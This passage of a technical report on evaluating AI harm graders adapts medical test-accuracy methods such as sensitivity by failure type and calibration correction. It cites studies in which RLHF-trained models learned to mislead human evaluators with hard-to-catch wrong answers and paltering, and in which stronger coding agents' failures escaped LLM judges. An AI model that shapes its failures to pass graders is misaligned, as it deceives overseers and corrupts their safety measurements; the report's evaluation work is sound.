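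Treating only the detected cases can change the mix of strains, as happened in an outbreak of chlamydia in Sweden. In 2006, researchers discovered a strain that lacked a stretch of DNA. Widely used tests from Abbott and Roche missed it because they targeted that stretch, while a test from Becton Dickinson targeted a different one. According to *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*, infected people with false negative results went untreated and spread the strain further.

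Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, found that the variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests, compared with 7% to 19% in counties that had used the Becton Dickinson test. Between early 2004 and early 2006, the share of positive tests fell from 7.8% to 6.7% in the first group and barely changed in the second. Someone comparing the counties could have concluded that chlamydia was declining where the tests were missing it. Missed treatment may not explain the whole difference between the counties, since the variant may have been present for longer in one of the worst-affected ones. AI failures don't infect one another, so the comparison applies only to the effect of removing the cases a test detects.

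Fixing failures can't by itself raise the number of subtle ones from 20 to 70. Training would also have to turn some blatant failures into subtle ones, or the new model would have to fail in situations that the old one handled well. Training against a grader could make blatant failures subtle, because a model can avoid a penalty either by no longer doing harm or by doing it in a form that the grader passes.

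The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic reward that imitates their ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which came from before training and which from after. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

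| Task | Reward used in training | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Imitates human ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Imitates general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The comparison uses the same questions, so people can't have accepted more wrong outputs just because the trained models failed on harder ones. The evaluators also put in at least as much effort on the trained models' outputs. But the outputs had changed. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while after training some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained models' programs were also harder to read, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

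Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused most of the problem. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another RLHF experiment. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top rating, but weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common.

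The two experiments show that training can make errors harder to catch without making them much rarer, but neither measured harmful outputs or a harm grader's sensitivity to them. Training against an automatic grader can also produce failures that are obvious to people, such as the barely readable summaries for which earlier models received high automatic scores. A failure that is hard for one grader to catch may therefore be obvious to another.

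### Stronger coding agents and less visible failures

A fixed grader can also become less accurate when developers upgrade the system it judges. Li (2026) tested this in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* with 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported problems in real software. All 35 used the same basic agent software, mostly with different language models. Li gave language-model judges each agent's patches for 250 problems. The judges saw the problem and the patch but not the agent's name or the results of the software's own tests, which Li used as the reference.

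Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts before the end, so the main analysis uses three. A failed patch that a judge accepts is called a false positive in the paper and a miss in this report.

| Judge | Miss rate, median agent | Range across agents | Correlation between agents' success rates and misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 0.83 |
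| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 0.76 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 0.87 |

The correlations compare each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same problem, so they do not simply reflect stronger agents failing on different problems. In this comparison, the judges' miss rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more successful half of the agents than for the less successful half. The correlations disappeared when Li shuffled the verdicts among agents with the same result on the same problem.

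In 271 cases the agent failed blatantly by submitting an empty patch, and all three judges rejected every one. Removing these cases lowered the average correlation only from 0.82 to 0.78, so the stronger agents' other failures must also have been harder to recognise, or have differed in some other way that affected the judges.

The effect on comparisons was smaller than one might expect from the miss rates. Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions before seeing any verdicts. Across the three judges, the judged change in success rate differed from the change in test results by 3.8 percentage points on average. The judges tended to overstate improvements. For example, all three judged that upgrading from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5 raised the success rate by 10 to 16 points, while the tests showed a rise of 4 points that could have been due to chance.

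In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge found a significant improvement that the tests could not establish. None of the judges confidently reversed a significant test result in these 20 pairs. In a simulation, judges whose errors did not depend on the agent disagreed with the tests' conclusions in 33% of comparisons, compared with 18% for the real judges. This is probably because weak judges shrink real differences between agents, and the real judges partly offset this by giving stronger agents extra credit.

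A separate test on customer-service conversations did produce a confident reversal of two models' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 9 percentage points more retail tasks than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Claude regularly broke a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the benchmark's reward did not penalize. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in nearly a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. If the reward defines failure, these rejections are false alarms, so the two models differed in the kind of successful output they produced. If breaking the rule also counts as failure, GPT-6 Sol may have been right.

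Li found the same association between success and misses in eight submissions that used different agent software, with an average correlation of 0.94. But these agents worked on the same 250 problems, so the result doesn't show that the pattern holds for other tasks.

The result may not apply to harm graders, because the failures were faulty code and the judges predicted whether a patch worked, not whether it would hurt anyone. The study is also observational, and the agents differed in many ways besides success rate, so it doesn't show that greater capability caused the misses. More persuasive summaries from stronger agents could have caused them, but in a randomised experiment, adding the summaries did not make the judges accept more failed patches on average.

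Tests can also reject a correct patch. A separate language model disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. It did not dispute more results for stronger agents, which is evidence against test errors as the explanation. However, no independent engineer has reviewed the patches. Li's code and individual verdicts are private, so other researchers can't easily check the analysis.

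### Reusing one model's error rates

Labelling outputs is expensive, so an evaluator might measure a grader's error rates on one model and use them for the next. James Fiedler examines this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If we apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to two models with the same sensitivity and specificity, most of the formula cancels and leaves

Corrected difference = (flagged rate of the new model − flagged rate of the old model) / J

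where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Since J is below 1 for any imperfect grader, the correction always enlarges the difference in flagged rates. In our example, the new model has 42 fewer flags, which becomes 47 fewer failures after division by 0.885. The true difference is 10, so the correction has made the error larger.

Dividing the measured difference between two models by J gives the true difference when the grader has the same error rates on both, because misclassification then shrinks the difference by a factor of J. Suppose J is 0.3 and a new coding agent solves 2 percentage points more problems. Its measured success rate rises by 0.6 points, and dividing by 0.3 recovers the 2 points. If the grader also misses more of the new agent's failures, and this adds another 5 points to its measured success rate, the measured improvement is 5.6 points, which is 3.6 too high.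 Dividing by 0.3 gives 18.7 points, which is 16.7 too high.

Fiedler found a severe case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen but only 0.09 on Gemma, barely better than chance. Mistral's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with its error rates on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The other judge also ranked Gemma below Qwen, and the same correction raised its error from about 16 points to 27.

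Most of the gap in J came from how the judge graded correct answers. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It caught similar shares of their wrong answers, 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. If wrong answers are the failures to be detected, the judge's specificity differed sharply between the models while its sensitivity differed little. The case shows that using the same error rates for both models can make a confident conclusion more wrong, but it doesn't show a judge missing one model's subtle failures.

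Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident reversal, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, although it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

Li tested the same shortcut on the 20 pairs of coding agents. Reusing the old version's error rates to correct the new version's score raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. More than a third of the corrected success rates fell below 0% or above 100%, so Li set them to the nearer of those two limits.

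Some of this increase would have occurred even if the judges had treated every agent's patches alike. When Li simulated such judges, reusing error rates multiplied the average error by about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also depended on the judge. On the smaller set of patches that Claude Opus 5.5 managed to grade, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

### When two models can share a calibration

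Applying one set of error rates to two models is defensible if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. This is a reasonable assumption for two batches of outputs from the same model on the same prompts. It is harder to justify when comparing a model before and after safety training, because the training is meant to change how the model responds.

Testing the assumption requires labels from both models. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. On the maths questions in MMLU-Pro, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet a shared correction using Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

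A grader can also have the same J on two models but different error rates. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 70% on the first model, and 70% and 80% on the second, J is 0.5 for both. Correcting the second model's failure rate with the grader's error rates on the first would make the estimate 20 percentage points too low. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

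The number of labels evaluators need depends on the gap in sensitivity they want to rule out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 labelled failures from each model. Regrading an old set of labelled outputs can't replace this comparison because, as Li points out, it shows whether the judge has changed but not whether the new model's outputs are harder to judge.

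In the two-model example, we can use the same sensitivity for both models within each kind of failure, because the grader detects blatant failures at the same rate in both models, and subtle failures too. But the categories have to capture what makes a failure hard to detect. Li found large differences between agents even on the same software problem, so sorting the failures by problem would not have been enough.

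If the error rates differ, evaluators can label both models' outputs on the same random sample of tasks and compare the models directly, but this can take many labels. Li calculates that detecting a five-point difference in success on future tasks would take about 778 labelled pairs if the two versions got different results on a quarter of the tasks. Combining the labels with a fairly good judge's verdicts would reduce the number to 613.

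A shared calibration may still be adequate if the difference between models is too large for a change in mix to explain. If the grader raises no false alarms, the ratio of the new model's failures to the old model's equals the same ratio of flags, multiplied by the grader's sensitivity on the old model and divided by its sensitivity on the new one. If we know only that each sensitivity lies between 30% and 95%, flags would have to fall by more than 68% to show that failures had fallen at all, so the 51% fall in the example isn't enough. For a grader whose sensitivity to every kind of failure lies between 90% and 95%, a fall of just over 5% would be enough, ignoring sampling noise.

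## Measuring sensitivity by type of failure

The easiest remedy for spectrum bias is to report a grader's sensitivity separately for each type of failure. An evaluator who already has a labelled validation set only has to sort its failures by type, although this often reveals that few of them are hard to detect. Other remedies require more labels, invented failures, or assumptions about failures that nobody has seen.

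### Separate figures and their intervals

In the running example, an evaluator would report a sensitivity of 95% for blatant failures and 30% for subtle ones, instead of 88.5% for both together. Each figure needs its own confidence interval because it is estimated from fewer failures than the combined figure. If the validation set has 50 subtle failures and the grader catches 15, its sensitivity to them is 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 320 subtle failures.

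The Pap smear study is a good model. Elie and Coste calculated the smear's sensitivity for groups of women defined by eight characteristics. They used Wilson's method for the confidence intervals, which is reliable for small groups. Applying that method to their papillomavirus figures gives an interval of about 92% to 97% for the 282 women with disease who had the virus, and 53% to 74% for the 73 who did not. The second interval is four times as wide, but the two are far enough apart to show that sensitivity differed between the groups.

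Showing that sensitivity is high takes a fair number of failures too. For the 95% lower confidence limit on sensitivity to reach 95%, the grader must catch 59 out of 59 failures of a given type. If it misses one, the evaluator needs 93 failures in total. Even a grader that catches 98% of such failures would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time.

Collecting hard cases by random sampling is slow. Subtle failures make up 60 of the 10,000 outputs in our example, so reviewers would have to read about 8,300 outputs to find 50 of them. Most evaluators will therefore search for subtle failures deliberately. Having more subtle failures in the validation set doesn't in itself distort the sensitivity figure for each type, but the search may favour the easier subtle failures.

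### Correcting within each type

Knowing the sensitivity for each type also makes it possible to correct the count within each type, as described earlier. That correction recovered the true total of 100 failures from the grader's 38 blatant and 18 subtle flags. It works only if reviewers sort the flagged failures correctly. Each flagged subtle failure counts as 3.3 failures in the estimate and each flagged blatant one as 1.05, so if reviewers put 6 of the 18 subtle failures in the blatant group, the estimate falls from 100 to 86.

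The evaluator also needs a fairly precise estimate of each sensitivity. With 50 subtle failures in the validation set, the 95% interval for the grader's sensitivity runs from about 19% to 44%, so the true number of subtle failures behind the 18 flagged ones could be anywhere from 41 to 94. That range is still wide, though narrower than the 35 to 120 we got from 20 validation failures. Even if the evaluator knew the sensitivity was exactly 30%, chance variation in how many subtle failures the grader caught would give the estimate of 60 a standard deviation of about 12.

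Narrower types make it more plausible that the grader treats all failures of one type alike, but they leave fewer labels for each type. Ameur and colleagues simulated this problem with records of AI agents, sorted into 48 combinations of length, kind of task and number of tool calls. They counted a combination as supported if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, and used pooled error rates for the rest.

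| Labelled records | Share of new records in supported combinations | Average error in the corrected success rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 |

The 4,800 labels averaged 100 per combination, but a fifth of the new records still fell in combinations with too few labels. A minimum of five failures is also low, because a grader that catches all five might have a sensitivity of only 55%.

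### Planted failures

Evaluators who can't find enough subtle failures can write some. They might write several versions of a harmful piece of advice, from one that states the harm openly to one where a reader would notice the harm only by checking a figure. Several experiments described earlier used a similar method. In one, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful responses as stories. Because the writer knows where the harm is, the reference label doesn't depend on a reviewer spotting it, though someone should still check that each version is harmful.

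Suppose an evaluator plants 50 failures at each of four levels of subtlety, and the grader gives these results (the numbers are invented).

| Level | Caught, out of 50 | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain) | 48 | 96% |
| 2 | 40 | 80% |
| 3 | 22 | 44% |
| 4 (well hidden) | 8 | 16% |

The overall figure, 118 out of 200 or 59%, has little meaning because the evaluator chose how many failures to plant at each level. The useful result is how quickly detection falls from one level to the next. A detection curve of the kind described earlier fits these results well if we treat the levels as evenly spaced. It drops below 90% about halfway between levels 1 and 2, and below 50% just before level 3. Fitting a curve also lets all 200 failures inform the sensitivity estimate at each level. At level 3, this shrinks the margin of error from about 14 percentage points to 9, provided the curve has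 the right shape. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend a similar approach in medicine, where logistic models can estimate a test's performance in small groups and across continuous characteristics such as blood pressure.

To calculate overall sensitivity from the curve, the evaluator needs to know what share of real failures falls at each level of subtlety. If 10% were at level 1, 20% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 50% at level 4, the grader would catch 42% of them.

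The main doubt about planted failures is whether they resemble natural ones. Changing one dose in an otherwise careful answer creates an isolated error, while a model that misunderstands a drug may make errors throughout. If a language model writes the failures, they may share stylistic habits that make them easier or harder for the grader to recognise. They may also be unconvincing. Software engineers rejected about a fifth of the coding sessions that a model generated for Deshpande and colleagues. Evaluators also can't plant harms they haven't thought of.

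One check is to have readers rate natural and planted failures for subtlety on the same scale, without knowing which is which, and compare how often the grader catches each kind at each level. If it misses far more of the natural ones at the same level, the scale leaves out something that affects the grader. The check is fairly weak with small samples. With 50 planted and 50 natural failures at level 3, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 percentage points.

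Planted failures are probably most useful for finding where a grader stops working and for comparing two graders on the same material. Using them to correct a failure rate is riskier, because the evaluator has to trust that they resemble real failures and that the estimated mix of real failure types is accurate.

### Labelling a random sample

Labelling a random sample of the graded outputs doesn't require defining types, but it is imprecise when failures are rare. In our example, 500 labels gave a standard error of about 31 failures.

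Reviewers can sometimes get a more precise estimate by labelling some outputs at a higher rate than others. Suppose they have checked all 56 flags and have 500 labels left for the unflagged outputs, which contain the other 44 failures. If they sample those outputs uniformly at random, the standard error of their estimate is about 29 failures. If the grader also gives a harm score, and 35 of the 44 failures are in the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged outputs, splitting the labels evenly between that tenth and the rest would lower the standard error to about 20. The reviewers have to weight each result to allow for the unequal sampling. They also have to sample the low-scoring outputs, since a kind of failure that the grader doesn't detect at all would be there.

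Ameur and colleagues tested audits of this sort, in which every output has a known chance of being labelled and a statistical model predicts the missing labels. A random audit of 12% of the new records had an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the type-by-type correction with 4,800 labels. This doesn't show that the audit needs fewer labels, because they don't report how many records the 12% represents. In their simulations, concentrating labels on the uncertain records brought only a small improvement over a uniform audit, whose variance was about 8% above the lowest possible.

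Ordinary confidence intervals aren't designed for reviewers to check the results as they go and stop once the answer looks clear. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 simulated records, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of runs, but they were wider.

A smaller sample may be enough if the evaluator only wants to know whether an old calibration still applies. Landesberg and Narayan label a few outputs from each new system and test whether the judge's adjusted scores are right on average. If they aren't, the evaluator must recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score for that system. In their experiment, the test detected an average gap of 0.31 for the deliberately unhelpful system, though the trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people. This test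 would work poorly for rare failures. In our example, the single-sensitivity correction is off by 37 failures per 10,000, which is not much more than the standard error from 500 labels.

### A kind of failure nobody has labelled

Suppose the system also produces 50 failures of a new kind, bringing the total to 150, and the grader catches failures of this kind 2% of the time. On average, it would flag one of the 50, and there is a 36% chance that it would flag none.

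If the grader does flag a failure of the new kind, reviewers will probably sort it into a type they know. Treating it as subtle raises the estimate from 100 to 103. Changing the weights of blatant and subtle failures doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator calculates those weights from the flags, which include almost no failures of the new kind. Even a reviewer who recognised the failure as new wouldn't know that it represented 50 failures.

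A random sample is more likely to include one. If reviewers label 500 of the 10,000 outputs, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50, though the reviewers still have to recognise it as harmful. A second grader that works differently might also help, as a different test did in the Swedish chlamydia outbreak.

If the evaluator can identify a group of outputs that the validation set doesn't cover, they can set limits on the overall rate without guessing how the grader performs on that group. Ameur and colleagues, who work with success rates, estimate the rate where they have validation data, then assume first that every uncovered output failed and then that every one succeeded. If the covered outputs contribute ν to the success rate and ρ is the share of outputs that are uncovered, the true success rate must lie between ν and ν + ρ, apart from sampling error.

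In the example with four groups of records, ν was 0.445 and ρ was 0.20, so the success rate had to be between 0.445 and 0.645. The true rate was 0.525. Applying the error rates from short records to all records gave an estimate of 0.431, which is below the lower limit. In terms of failures, the limits are 35.5% and 55.5%, the true rate is 47.5%, and the estimate is 56.9%. An evaluator who has good reason to think that between 20% and 60% of the uncovered outputs succeeded can narrow the limits on the success rate to 0.485 and 0.565.

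The same approach is much less informative when failures are rare. If the validation set didn't cover 2% of our 10,000 outputs, the upper limit would rise by 200 failures, which is twice the number we were trying to count. The evaluator also has to know which outputs the set doesn't cover. If the 50 new failures occur in ordinary-looking conversations, they will seem to belong to groups the validation set covers, and the limits will be wrong.

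### Trying several miss rates

A sensitivity analysis shows how an estimate changes as the evaluator varies an assumption they can't check. (This use of "sensitivity" is unrelated to the sensitivity of a test.) Here the grader has flagged 56 failures, and the evaluator has to assume its miss rate.

| Assumed miss rate | Estimated failures per 10,000 outputs |
| --- | --- |
| 11.5% (the validation set) | 63 |
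| 30% | 80 |
| 44% (the original 100 failures) | 100 |
| 60% | 140 |
| 80% | 280 |

This takes a minute to produce, needs no new labels, and can help with a release decision. For a developer who has decided not to release a system with more than 150 failures per 10,000 outputs, the estimate crosses that limit when the miss rate is about 63%. The developer can then consider whether a miss rate that high is plausible, given what is known about similar graders. If the 50 unseen failures exist, the real miss rate is 62%.

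The limits from Ameur and colleagues hold whatever happens in the uncovered outputs, while the value of a sensitivity analysis depends on the range of miss rates it covers. A developer who tried 5%, 10% and 15% would get similar, reassuring answers. Ameur and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in estimating success rates from three judges without human labels. The usual method assumes that the judges make independent errors, and in one simulated example it gave 50.2% when the truth was 52.5%. Allowing for the amount of dependence in the simulation widened the answer to a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. But an evaluator can't learn the right allowance from the judges' verdicts alone. Ameur and colleagues say it must come from human labels, separate tests, or a range fixed in advance. A range of miss rates could also sensibly be based on human labels or fixed in advance, and planted failures could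 serve as the separate tests.

### What medical standards ask for

Medicine has two widely used checklists for studies of test accuracy. STARD lists what investigators should report, and its current version is *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). QUADAS-2 helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results and whether its patients match the ones the reviewers care about.

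QUADAS-2 has three questions about how a study chose its patients, which NICE's *Appendix F* reproduces for people writing British health guidance. They cover whether the investigators enrolled consecutive patients or a random sample, whether they avoided recruiting patients and healthy controls separately, and whether they avoided inappropriate exclusions. According to the tool's background document, *QUADAS-2* (2022), leaving out patients who are difficult to diagnose can make a test look too accurate. The document describes studies of an antibody test for rheumatoid arthritis in which sensitivity was higher among patients with a confirmed diagnosis than among those with a suspected one. Leaving out the most obvious cases can make a test look less accurate than it is.

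Under STARD, a study should report the distribution of severity among people with the disease. According to *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy*, it should also report how investigators chose the sample size, how they handled indeterminate results, and which analyses of variation in accuracy they planned in advance. A report on a harm grader could follow both checklists closely.

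| What the medical checklists cover | What a grader report would state |
| --- | --- |
| How patients entered the study | Where the failures came from, and whether a grader helped to select them |
| Exclusions | How many outputs the evaluators dropped, and why |
| Severity among people with the disease | The number of failures of each type and level of subtlety |
| Variation in accuracy | Sensitivity for each type with an interval, and whether the evaluators chose the types before seeing any verdicts |
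| Sample size | The planned number of failures of each type, and the reason for it |
| Indeterminate results | How the evaluators counted ambiguous verdicts and refusals to grade |
| Match with the intended patients | The AI system and setting to which the figures should apply |

In our running example, the report would state that 180 of the 200 failures in the validation set were blatant and 20 were subtle, and that the grader caught 171 of the blatant failures and 6 of the subtle ones. Readers could then recalculate the sensitivity for a different mix and see that the estimate for subtle failures was based on only 20 cases.

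Pavlou and colleagues recommend a cautious rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an ambiguous result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. In a meta-analysis of heart scans, this rule gave an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for other methods. Under the same rule, a verdict of "Controversial" on a harmful output would count as a miss.

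In February 2026, QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now judge the risk of bias for each estimate rather than for a study as a whole. This would suit grader reports, because a sensitivity estimate may be sound for blatant failures but doubtful for subtle ones.

However, even in a field with an established reporting checklist, studies can omit the information most relevant to spectrum bias. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported 66% of the checklist items on average. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Strategies for Identifying SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Clinical Practice* found that only 35% of studies of Covid tests described how they had selected patients, and a large majority omitted the distribution of severity.

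### Who chooses the types

An evaluator may divide failures into types that have little to do with what makes a failure hard to catch. Suppose the types are two topics, violence and fraud. If 90% of the validation failures in each topic are blatant, the grader's sensitivity is 88.5% for both, and the evaluator may conclude that sensitivity hardly varies by type. But if only 40% of the real failures in each topic are blatant, the corrected count is still 63 when the true count is 100, as it was with a single sensitivity figure.

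Of the eight characteristics that Elie and Coste examined in the Pap smear data, only papillomavirus and the place of testing made a large difference to sensitivity in the ordinary readings. For the other six (age, smoking, European origin, education, menopause and contraception), sensitivity differed between groups by no more than five percentage points. Investigators who had recorded only smoking would have found sensitivities of 90% and 88%, and would have missed the gap between 95% and 64%.

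Elie and Coste used regression to find which characteristics mattered independently of the others. Evaluators could do the same with a grader's misses, using features such as length, topic, style and the expertise needed to recognize the harm. But testing many features is likely to turn up some differences that aren't real. If an evaluator tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. This is a good reason to separate planned comparisons from exploratory ones, as STARD recommends, and to confirm any surprising result on new failures.

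Reporting sensitivity by type still seems worthwhile, even though some researchers, as Elie and Coste report, have called the accuracy of medical tests "unpredictable" because it depends on too many factors. A well-chosen division into types can remove most of the error, and a bad one usually gives about the same estimate as a single sensitivity would, with wider intervals. The objection is stronger against treating similar figures across a few types as proof that the grader works equally well on everything.

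Reading the failures that a grader missed in a random sample can suggest divisions that nobody had considered. In our example, though, 500 labelled outputs would contain only about two such failures, so finding a pattern could take several rounds of labelling.
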